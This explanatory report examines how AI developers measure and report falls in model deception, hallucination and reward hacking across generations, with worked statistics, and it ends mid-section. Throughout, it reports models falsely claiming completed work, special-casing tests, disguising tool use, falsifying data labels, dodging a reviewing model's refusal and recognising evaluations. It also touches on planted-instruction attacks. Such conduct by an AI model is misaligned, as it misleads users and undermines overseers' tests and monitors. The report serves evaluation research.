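# How much reported AI deception, hallucination and reward hacking fall from one model generation to the next

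## What does a reported reduction in misbehaviour measure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent facts, claim work they never did, cheat on tasks or overstep limits that a user or company has set. The companies that build the most capable models ("frontier" models) test for these failures before release and publish the results in a document that most of them call a system card or model card. Many cards compare the new model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes Astra as "better aligned" than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra behaves more as its makers and users intend.

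A reported reduction in misbehaviour compares two models' failure rates on some test. How much the reduction means depends on what the developer counted as a failure, what it divided the count by, which prompts it used and who judged the answers.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Deception, in this field, means misleading the user about what the model did, knows or can do. For example, a chatbot asked to check a contract against last year's version might reply that the two match after opening only one of them. Hallucination is a false or invented statement presented as fact, such as plausible opening hours for a restaurant when the model never looked them up. The model may show no sign of knowing that the statement is false.

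Reward hacking takes its name from training, in which a scoring program rewards some of the model's attempts and so makes similar attempts more likely. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a harmless example. Anthropic asked its models to write a function that computes integrals, and planted an error in the fourth test, which expected 0.152621 where the right answer is about 0.8427, so no correct function can pass. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function and, when that function failed the fourth test, added lines that recognise the test inputs and return the expected numbers, which programmers call special-casing the tests.

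Rule-breaking means acting beyond the permission given or working around a stated restriction. For example, an assistant that only has permission to read a shared calendar might delete a colleague's meeting to make room for one its user wants.

The four categories overlap, and developers classify the same act differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and classifies it as a form of reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same habit among deceptive behaviours. Williams and colleagues also track "fabricated facts", which they define as information the model presents as true although its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes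 before answering) indicates otherwise. Such fabrications are both hallucinations and lies. Because of this overlap, nobody can add up the categories to get a total, and a fall in "deception" at one company may include acts that another company counts in a different category.

### What the rate counts

A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Developers count opportunities in several ways, and the choice can make an improvement appear or disappear.

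The size of a reported fall in hallucination depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per answer. In a hypothetical example, an old model makes 10 factual claims per answer and gets 2% of them wrong, while its successor makes 20 and gets 1% wrong. The error rate per claim has halved, but if the errors are independent, about 18% of answers from either model contain at least one. OpenAI's Astra card reports the per-answer rate, in which a response fails if it contains any error. A model that made fewer claims per answer would do better on this measure even if its claims were no more accurate.

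The number of attempts allowed also affects the reported reduction. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attack, tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions planted in material the model reads while working. The headline figure counts a scenario as a failure if at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra on this measure. Allowing many attempts tends to make the relative difference between models smaller. For example, if one model fails 20% of single attempts and another fails 10%, then over 15 independent attempts the first fails at least once 96% of the time and the second 79% of the time, a reduction of about a fifth instead of a half.

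One task may involve hundreds of separate actions for a coding agent but a single reply for a chatbot. A misbehaviour rate of 0.1% per task is therefore quite different from a rate of 0.1% per reply.

### Fold reduction

The fold reduction is the old model's rate divided by the new model's rate on the same test. A fall from 8% to 2% is a fourfold reduction, or 4×. A value below 1 means the failure became more common. If the rate drops by a fraction p, the fold reduction is 1/(1 − p).

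| Percentage fall | Fold reduction | An 8% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4% |
| 67% | 3× | 2.7% |
| 75% | 4× | 2% |
| 90% | 10× | 0.8% |
| 99% | 100× | 0.08% |

The percentages in this table get closer together as the reductions get larger. Going from a 90% reduction to a 99% reduction cuts the remaining misbehaviour by another factor of ten, even though it adds fewer percentage points than going from 50% to 67%, which cuts it by a factor of 1.5.

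The conversion is needed because developers mix their units, sometimes within one document. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that Sol's rate of misrepresentation in coding tasks exceeds Astra's "by 4x", that Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags in a simulation (2.1×), and that robustness to planted instructions in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Where a higher score is better, the ratio has to be calculated from the failure rate, which is 100% minus the score. Failures in the robustness test fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly eighteenfold, although the rise of three and a half percentage points looks like the smallest gain of the three.

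Ratios belong on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A fall from 8% to 4% and a fall from 0.8% to 0.4% are both twofold, so they have the same length on a logarithmic axis, while the second is almost invisible on an ordinary one. Ratios should also be averaged using logarithms. If a rate halves on one test (2×) and doubles on another (0.5×), the plain average is 1.25×, which wrongly indicates an improvement. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1×, or no change. Reductions over successive generations multiply, so a twofold reduction followed by a threefold one is sixfold, and the two steps add on a logarithmic axis. Williams and colleagues use a measure similar to the fold reduction, dividing the larger rate by the smaller regardless of which came first, and they plot predicted against actual rates on logarithmic axes.

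The absolute rate still matters. A tenfold reduction in misbehaviour that happened once in a million replies may matter less to users than a 1.3-fold reduction in misbehaviour that happened daily.

### Where the rates come from

Most published figures come from stress tests, which use prompts chosen because they are likely to provoke a failure. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. According to the GPT-5.4 card, it introduced these sets because models already scored so well on its older, easier tests that there was little room left to show progress. OpenAI also states that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

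A production rate is how often a behaviour occurs in real use of a released model. It is the figure most users would care about, but only the developer has the logs to compute it, and only after people have begun using the model.

Deployment simulation estimates the same number before release. In the version Williams and colleagues describe, OpenAI takes a uniform sample of recent conversations with the current model, strips identifying details and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A grader labels the replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast of the production rate. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. They report results per 100,000 replies because the behaviours are rare.

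Failure rates from the different methods cannot be compared directly. From replayed conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 failures per 100,000. The same model failed 21% of the time on the harassment stress test, according to figures from Williams and colleagues, which is some 450 times the estimated rate. It is a separate question whether *ratios* between models carry over from stress tests to real use, and models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

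The grader is usually another language model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for each category, and included the chain of thought when checking for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. There is little alternative, because people could not read hundreds of thousands of conversations. But graders make mistakes, and these do not cancel when one rate is divided by another. If a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it reports true rates of 8% and 2% as 8.9% and 3.0%, so a fourfold reduction looks threefold. It reports true rates of 0.8% and 0.2% as about 1.8% and 1.2%, so a fourfold reduction looks like 1.5×. Missed failures can instead make the reduction look too large. This happens if the grader misses a larger share of the new model's failures, perhaps because they are subtler. If it misses half the failures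 of both models, the ratio does not change.

The size of a reported reduction can depend greatly on the method of measurement. Anthropic measured cheating on one set of coding problems in two reasonable ways. A classifier that looked for special-casing gave rates of 44% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 9% for Claude Opus 4, a 4.9-fold reduction. Tests hidden from the models, which a special-cased solution would tend to fail, gave 23% and 13%, a 1.8-fold reduction.

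### Few failures, or none

A reduction reported as a ratio is sensitive to errors in the smaller rate. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time on unsolvable tasks when the prompt told it not to, but corrected the figure to 19% in September 2025. Sonnet 3.7's rate on those tasks was 80%, so the correction changed the reduction from sixteenfold to about fourfold.

That was an error, but chance does similar things when failures are few. Suppose a developer runs 300 trials on each of two models. The old one fails 24 times (8%) and the new one 6 times (2%), so the observed reduction is fourfold. Had the developer drawn another 300 trials, the new model might easily have failed 3 times or 10. The standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For a ratio of two rates it is simplest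 to work with the logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n),

where a and b are the two counts of failures and n is the number of trials per model. With a = 24, b = 6 and n = 300 this comes to 0.45. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39; adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.51 and 2.27, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 1.7× to 9.6×. The new model is probably better. Whether it is slightly better or nearly ten times better, the data cannot settle.

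The term 1/b contributes most of the uncertainty because b is the smaller count. With ten times as many trials and the same rates (240 failures against 60), the interval narrows to between 3.0× and 5.3×. The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Three hundred small variations on ten scenarios provide less information than 300 different scenarios, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

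Suppose the new model does not fail in any of its 300 trials. The fold reduction can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing 8 by zero, and calling the model "infinitely better" would be wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the developer treats the old rate of 8% as exact, it can say that the rate fell at least about eightfold. It cannot give a finite best estimate of the reduction, because the true rate could be 0.5% or 0.001%.

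Researchers sometimes add a small constant to keep the ratio finite when a count is zero. Williams and colleagues replace K failures in N trials with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is known as Jeffreys smoothing. This has little effect when counts are large, but when a count is zero, the ratio depends mostly on the number of trials. If the older model fails 8% of the time and the newer one never fails, the ratio is 49 with 300 trials per model (24 failures against none) and 481 with 3,000 (240 against none).

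Rates of zero are common in recent cards. OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of 0.00% for "dots", its always-on agents powered by Astra, on a 151-task test with misleading notifications. By the rule of three, the true rate on such tasks could be as high as 2%, so the result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. More trials would lower that limit but would not show how the agents behave on other kinds of task. OpenAI itself says that another zero in the card, from a test with two planted targets, offers limited evidence about other tasks.

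### Comparing like with like

A fold reduction measures a change in the model only if both models were tested with the same prompts, grader, settings and safeguards. OpenAI writes in the Astra card's section on harmful requests that policies, graders and datasets evolve, so scores in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. The comparison value for an older model may also come from a later version than the one OpenAI tested at launch, so the "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a September comparison is not necessarily the version described in Sol's own card.

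Small revisions to a test can noticeably change the rate it reports. One of OpenAI's tests records whether a coding agent tries to get round a refusal by Auto-review, a second model that screens risky commands. In the first edition of the Astra card, Sol did so in 5% of runs. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI added results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which Sol's rate is 7.3%. If someone compared two models by dividing a rate from one version by a rate from the other, the change in the test alone would put the result off by a factor of almost 1.5.

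Settings and safeguards can affect the reported reduction more. When OpenAI ran its models through simulated office work, the overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a 5.5-fold reduction. With a written policy that told the models when to stop and ask the user, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a 2.7-fold reduction. Both comparisons are fair because each tests the two models under the same instructions. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would give a 6.3-fold reduction, but part of that would be due to the policy rather than the new model.

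Even under identical conditions, a test can favour a newer model if its problems were chosen because an older model did badly on them. Anthropic hand-picked its set of difficult coding problems from those on which Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to cheat. Some of that cheating was presumably chance, so Sonnet 3.7 would probably have done a little better on a second run of the same problems. A new model therefore starts with an advantage that doesn't come from its training. OpenAI similarly notes that attackers wrote its set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals) to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' lower scores are expected. Developers have good reasons to test for known faults, and fixing them is real progress, but faults that nobody selected for may not improve by the same amount.

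The safest comparison, then, uses rates from a single table, with both models run together. A longer history requires multiplying the ratios between successive generations, which can't be done across a gap where a developer retired the test. Williams and colleagues instead recomputed the older GPT-5 rates after the graders had changed, but outsiders can't do that without access to the original prompts and graders.

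### Which developers publish comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates for old and new models side by side, including rates of deception and reward hacking. Other large developers publish less information that outsiders can use to compare models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro on content safety, tone and unjustified refusals, but gives each result as an absolute percentage increase or decrease. A two-point fall could be from 4% to 2%, a twofold reduction, or from 40% to 38%, almost no relative change. Without the starting rate, we can't compute the fold reduction. A companion document for the previous model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers four dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the company's approach to misalignment as "exploratory".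 Google is still publishing model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists seven dated between late August and early November 2026, including one for its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's AI company, sorts its behavioural tests under malicious use and loss of control, and sets out to describe the safety profile of that one model. Meta's record is mixed. In 2025 Fortune reported that safety experts had criticised the card for its Llama 4 model as thin, along with Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* places Meta's newer Muse Spark in a later phase of reporting, with explicit thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. A threshold answers a different question, however. It tells a reader whether a model is on the acceptable side of a line, and two successive models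 can both be on that side while one of them lies to its users three times as often.

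## How far have rates of lying to users fallen?

OpenAI has published deception rates for a series of models from o3, released in April 2025, to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Most of its comparisons show a reduction, some very large, but on a few tests the newer model misled users more often than the older one. The figures cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't be applied to Claude or Grok.

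According to OpenAI, o3 sometimes claimed actions it had never performed, reported unfinished tasks as complete and made up prior experiences.

### From o3 to GPT-5

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran a deception monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The monitor reads the chain of thought, so it can catch a model that notes in its reasoning that a file wouldn't open and then tells the user what the file contains. It flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5, a 2.3-fold reduction.

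When OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If 19% of the flags are wrong for both models, the ratio between their rates stays at 2.3. But the monitor may wrongly flag the same number of honest replies for both models. In that case, subtracting 0.9 percentage points (19% of o3's rate) from both rates leaves 3.9% and 1.2%, a 3.3-fold reduction.

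Deception fell in every category that OpenAI measured except one. The exception was that GPT-5 more often chose not to cite sources when its instructions required it. In many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite, so the increase is probably less serious than it sounds.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically against this kind of lying. A model can learn to deceive if a grader sometimes rewards confident false answers. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the search tool or removed something the question depended on, such as an image.

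The stress tests used similar situations, and most of the reductions were larger than in real conversations:

- On coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, the deception rate fell from 47% to 17% (2.8×). It fell for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle.
- When the browsing tools were broken, it fell from 61% to 11% (5.5×).
- On CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from which OpenAI had removed the charts, it fell from 87% to 9% (9.7×).

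OpenAI also ran AbstentionBench, a public benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that tests whether a model declines to answer questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have abstained, against 44% for o3. The share missed therefore fell from 56% to 47%, a factor of only 1.2. GPT-5 improved most on tests that closely resembled its training, less in ordinary conversations, and least on a benchmark that OpenAI had not built around o3's known faults. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5 had partly learned to handle broken tools and missing images in particular.

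### Did lying increase with GPT-5.1?

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported deception rates in production of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for its successor, GPT-5.2. The rate fell by a factor of 4.8, about twice the size of the previous reduction. Someone who reads 20 replies a day would see about one deceptive reply every three days instead of three every two days.

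However, OpenAI had reported a deception rate of 2.1% for GPT-5 in August. Either GPT-5.1 deceived users almost four times as often as GPT-5, or OpenAI had changed how it measured deception. The December rates come from A/B tests, in which OpenAI gives some users the new model before release and others the old one, and the monitor may also have changed.

The rise was probably real. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's 1.6% as "significantly lower than GPT-5.1 and slightly lower than GPT-5", and it appears to use the same monitoring for all of these comparisons. If the monitor had simply become stricter, GPT-5 would also have scored far above 1.6%, rather than slightly above it. This isn't proof, because OpenAI could have been comparing the new figure with the one from August.

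The stress tests suggest a new kind of deception in GPT-5.1. Its deception rates with broken tools (9.4%) and on impossible coding tasks (17.6%) were close to those OpenAI had published for GPT-5, so the faults that OpenAI had trained against had mostly not returned. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.1 on prompts resembling conversations in which earlier models had been deceptive. Its rate on these was 11.8%, only 1.5 times its rate in ordinary traffic, compared with 3.4 times for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 therefore seems to have misled users in conversations where earlier models had not.

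OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 may explain what GPT-5.1 was doing. It lists two deceptive behaviours that OpenAI's researchers had found in GPT-5.1: asking for unnecessary confirmations, and using the calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources, which is apparently the calculator hacking described earlier. Neither behaviour requires a broken tool or an impossible task, so OpenAI's older stress tests would have missed both.

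If GPT-5's true rate on the December measure was between 1.6% and 2.1%, GPT-5.1 was deceptive 3.7 to 4.8 times as often. In that case, most of GPT-5.2's reduction only reversed the increase in GPT-5.1. Dividing o3's 4.8% by GPT-5.2's 1.6% gives a threefold reduction since o3, although the two rates come from different cards. Multiplying the two reductions that OpenAI reported, 2.3 and 4.8, would give an elevenfold reduction, but that leaves out the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

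### GPT-5.2: fewer lies in real use, more on tests

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on several of the stress tests in OpenAI's card. Its deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on impossible coding tasks and barely changed with broken browsing tools (9.4% to 9.1%). On chart questions with the charts removed, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54% when the prompt was lenient about answer format, and from 34.3% to 88.8% when it was strict, as in "Only output an integer".

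OpenAI attributes the last result to GPT-5.2 putting the formatting instruction first. A model told to output only an integer can't say that the chart is missing without disobeying. Consistent with this, strict instructions raised GPT-5.2's rate of inventing answers by 35 percentage points but made no difference to GPT-5.1, which answered about 34% of the questions either way. But GPT-5.2 still invented an answer more than half the time when it was free to explain the problem, so strict instructions account for only part of the increase from GPT-5.1.

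OpenAI attributes the coding result to tasks that did not match the code the model had been given. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch, which OpenAI calls arguably benign because the model tried to do what the user asked rather than claiming success without trying. If so, the test overstates the increase in dishonesty. OpenAI does not give the rate without these tasks, so it is unclear whether dishonesty would still have increased.

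The geometric mean of the six ratios in the card is 1.1×, or almost no change between the two models, but it is of little use because it gives questions about missing charts as much weight as all of ChatGPT's traffic. A production rate weights each kind of deception by how often it happens in real use, so it can fall steeply while the model gets worse in rare situations. That rate would be a poor guide for a company whose customers often encounter those situations, such as one that runs the model on scanned documents that sometimes fail to load.

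The production rate also depends on whether the model's chain of thought reveals the deception. In April 2026 OpenAI added measurements of monitorability to its older cards. GPT-5 was more monitorable than o3 on average, so the monitor probably caught a larger share of GPT-5's lies, and the true reduction between those two models may be larger than 2.3-fold. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5, so the small decline in the rate between them could partly reflect lies that the monitor missed. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is too large for a modest loss of monitorability to explain.

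### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5: no clear fall

For its next two models, OpenAI used deployment simulations to estimate deception before release. It reported the estimates by category and did not claim an overall reduction. OpenAI concluded only that releasing GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour. It treats these estimates mainly as a way to detect models that have become much worse.

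OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was more deceptive than GPT-5.4 in some categories and less in others. The rate of "fabricated facts" went up. OpenAI suspects that some of this increase is not real, because removing identifying details from the conversations may cause the grader to flag honest replies and may have affected the two models differently.

Small changes in either direction are weak evidence of a real difference. OpenAI found that even when GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, the estimated rates differed from those in the original conversations. Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. Some of that error should cancel when OpenAI replays the same conversations with both models, but not if it affects one model more than the other, as OpenAI suspects it does for fabricated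 facts. The simulations are accurate enough to rule out a disastrous increase in lying, but not to show whether GPT-5.5 lied 20% more or 20% less than GPT-5.4.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to the GPT-6 models

GPT-5.6 Sol is the main baseline for recent claims of progress, because OpenAI compares its GPT-6 models with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) presents Sol as the new flagship. After reading the card, the newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6* that Sol had "a lying problem".

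The Astra card reports two tests of how often Sol and Astra mislead users. OpenAI ran both at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model think longest before it answers. In the coding-deception test, a model works on programming tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke dishonesty. The grader looks for misleading statements in the model's final message, such as a claim to have run a check that it never ran, or to be still working in the background. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In the broken-search test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not mention that the tool was unavailable, and Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

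The tests give different reductions partly because the coding test covers many kinds of false statement and the search test covers only one. When a total combines several kinds of failure, it depends heavily on the kind that improves least. Suppose an old model makes each of four kinds of false claim in 5% of tasks, never two at once, so that it fails 20% of the time. In its successor, three of the four fall tenfold to 0.5% and the fourth only to 3.5%. The new total is 5%, a fourfold reduction, even though three of the four kinds improved as much as in the search test.

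The search test is also easier to pass and to grade. A model that has learned to mention a missing tool will pass nearly every time, and the grader only has to check whether the message mentions it. To grade a coding task, the grader has to compare what the model claimed with what it did over many steps. That makes wrong flags more likely, and they make a reduction look smaller.

OpenAI's earlier results fit this explanation. From o3 to GPT-5, deception with broken tools fell about twice as much as deception in coding (5.5× and 2.8×). On 22 September 2026 OpenAI reran slightly updated versions of both tests, and the pattern held for GPT-6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Luna. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol's deception fell nearly 16× with the broken search tool and nearly 8× in coding. For Luna the reductions were nearly 3× and more than 3×. How much a test overstates or understates progress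 in honesty therefore depends on which models are compared as well as on the test.

Those figures do not show that GPT-6 Sol lies half as often as the more capable Astra in coding, because Astra's 4× reduction comes from the original test and GPT-6 Sol's 8× from the updated one.

The broken-search test shows how unstable a large ratio can be. A week after the rerun, in an appendix on its always-on agents, OpenAI published failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. That is a 49-fold reduction, but the same two models had differed tenfold on 3 September. Since Sol's rate could not have exceeded 100%, the tenfold figure implies that Astra's was at most 10%, or about 8% if Sol's was also about 78% then. The updated version of the test may account for the change, although OpenAI does not say which version it used.

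When OpenAI gave Astra a simulated time budget instead of maximum reasoning effort, Astra failed 2.5% to 3.3% of the time, which would make the reduction 24-fold to 31-fold. A difference of less than two percentage points in Astra's rate therefore halves the fold reduction. In all these versions, at least under test conditions, Astra nearly always admits that it could not search, and Sol usually doesn't.

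Sol's 77.8% failure rate is far higher than GPT-5.2's 9.1% in OpenAI's older test with broken browsing tools, but the two rates can't be compared directly. The older test returned an error for each browser call and measured deception, while the newer one counts any reply that doesn't mention the missing tool as a failure, even a correct answer from memory. If Sol was in fact less honest than its predecessors about broken tools, part of Astra's improvement is a recovery, like GPT-5.2's after GPT-5.1.

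OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions it adds to its own products to discourage deception. ChatGPT users may therefore have seen a smaller difference between Sol and Astra, because instructions help most where a model would otherwise fail often. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, low-severity flags for deception, among other categories, became less common with Astra.

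### Outside tests by Apollo Research

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for strategic deception, has examined several OpenAI models before release. One of its tests of Astra shows the largest reduction in deception for any pair of OpenAI models. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs (36%) and Astra in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%), according to OpenAI. This is a reduction of about 212×. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from roughly 120× to 360×, and even the lower end is far above any reduction in OpenAI's own tests.

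Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm models' welfare. When Astra did falsify data, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a human who asked about it, or withheld a correction.

Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for its tests. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

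Apollo Research had faced a milder form of the problem a year earlier. In its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would be graded in 48% of samples, and in 14% it showed that it knew the test was about alignment. Samples in which the model recognised the test contained fewer covert actions overall, but the correlation had no consistent direction within individual test environments. The overall pattern arose because some environments were both easier to recognise as tests and less likely to provoke deception. Apollo Research therefore no longer regards the correlation as clear evidence that GPT-5 was honest because it was being watched, though it could not rule that out.

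The table lists the comparisons for which OpenAI's cards give two rates or a ratio. Values below 1× are increases.

| Models | Measure | Older model | Newer model | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | Real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3× |
| | Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 2.8× |
| | Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5× |
| | Missing charts | 87% | 9% | 9.7× |
| | Unanswerable questions missed | 56% | 47% | 1.2× |
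| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% | 4.8× |
| | Prompts that had led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% | 2.2× |
| | Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% | 1.0× |
| | Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% | 0.7× |
| | Missing charts, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% | 0.6× |
| | Missing charts, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% | 0.4× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Coding deception | ratio only | ratio only | 4× |
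| | Broken search tool, 3 September | ratio only | ratio only | 10× |
| | Broken search tool, 29 September | 77.8% | 1.6% | 49× |
| | False data labels (Apollo's test) | 36% | 0.17% | 212× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | Coding deception, updated test | ratio only | ratio only | nearly 8× |
| | Broken search tool, updated test | ratio only | ratio only | nearly 16× |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | Coding deception, updated test | ratio only | ratio only | over 3× |
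| | Broken search tool, updated test | ratio only | ratio only | nearly 3× |

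## How far have rates of fabricated facts fallen?

OpenAI's models have not become more reliable about facts with every release. Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, gave false answers more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of questions about people. OpenAI later used o3 as the baseline for the largest factual improvements it reported for GPT-5, so those improvements may partly reverse the earlier decline.

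### From o3 to GPT-5

GPT-5 came in two main versions. The fast version replaced GPT-4o, and the slower reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, replaced o3. The deception tests used GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI ran both versions and their predecessors, with web browsing on, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and looked for errors.

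The share of claims containing an error fell by 65% (2.9×) from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, and the share of replies with at least one major error fell by 78% (4.5×). The falls from GPT-4o to the fast version of GPT-5 were much smaller, at 26% per claim (1.35×) and 44% per reply (1.8×). Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives the share of claims containing an error as 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for GPT-5, which matches the 26% fall.

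The reductions per reply are larger partly because the rate per reply includes only major errors, while the rate per claim also includes minor ones. Major errors may have fallen more than minor ones, or the GPT-5 models may make fewer claims in each reply.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This eases the concern that the grader misses errors, but it doesn't establish how often the grader marks true claims as false. Such mistakes would make the reductions look smaller than they are.

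### How much of the improvement comes from browsing?

A model with a search tool can copy a date from a page it has just read instead of recalling it. Its accuracy then depends on whether it searched, what it found and how carefully it read. A new model can therefore make far fewer errors just by searching more often.

Suppose two models both get 40% of a set of questions wrong when they answer from memory and 4% wrong when they search. The old model searches for half of the questions and the new one for 90%. The old model's error rate is 22% and the new one's is 7.6%, a 2.9-fold reduction. Without the search tool, both models get 40% wrong and there is no reduction.

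OpenAI also tested its reasoning models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, on prompts from two public benchmarks that ask for long answers. LongFact asks for detailed accounts of things, people or concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies. GPT-5 Thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 when both could browse. It also made over five times fewer when neither could, which better searching can't explain.

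But GPT-5 Thinking improved little on SimpleQA, a set of short-answer factual questions. Without web access, o3 answered 46% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 Thinking 40%, a reduction by a factor of only 1.15. They answered almost the same share correctly, 54% and 55%, so GPT-5 Thinking had gained hardly any knowledge of the kind SimpleQA tests.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 Thinking had become more selective about what it claims. A request for a biography doesn't call for any particular fact, so the model can leave out a birth year it might get wrong. A SimpleQA question asks for one specific fact, so a model that doesn't have the right answer can avoid an error only by declining. GPT-5 Thinking declined about 5% of the questions and o3 almost none. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory. The training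 to reduce errors from memory seems to have worked mainly where the model could choose which facts to include.

The long-answer test may understate the improvement because OpenAI used o3 as the grader. o3 first listed the claims in each answer, then checked them online in batches of ten. If some of o3's factual errors persist even after a web search, it would tend to miss them in its own answers but catch GPT-5's errors.

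ChatGPT browses by default, but many requests that software developers send to OpenAI's models don't use browsing. A company that uses GPT-5 Thinking without browsing to answer short factual questions should expect something closer to the 1.15-fold reduction than the 2.9-fold one.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The website Aigazine described the same results as a drop of roughly 30 to 40% and one of the biggest factual improvements in the GPT-5 series.

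Both descriptions fit the figures that Aigazine gives. GPT-5 made errors in 1.1% of its claims, GPT-5.1 in 1.5% and GPT-5.2 in 0.8%. The shares of replies with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 1.9-fold per claim and 1.5-fold per reply, but on GPT-5 only 1.4-fold and 1.3-fold, because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Deception rates in real conversations followed the same pattern across the three models.

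A fall from 1.5% to 0.8% is less than one percentage point, so many readers would call the two rates "on par". OpenAI reports that, with browsing, GPT-5.2's error rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including tax, law and current events. At rates this low, the grader's mistakes could account for a good part of the remaining errors.

### GPT-5.5: better claims, but more of them

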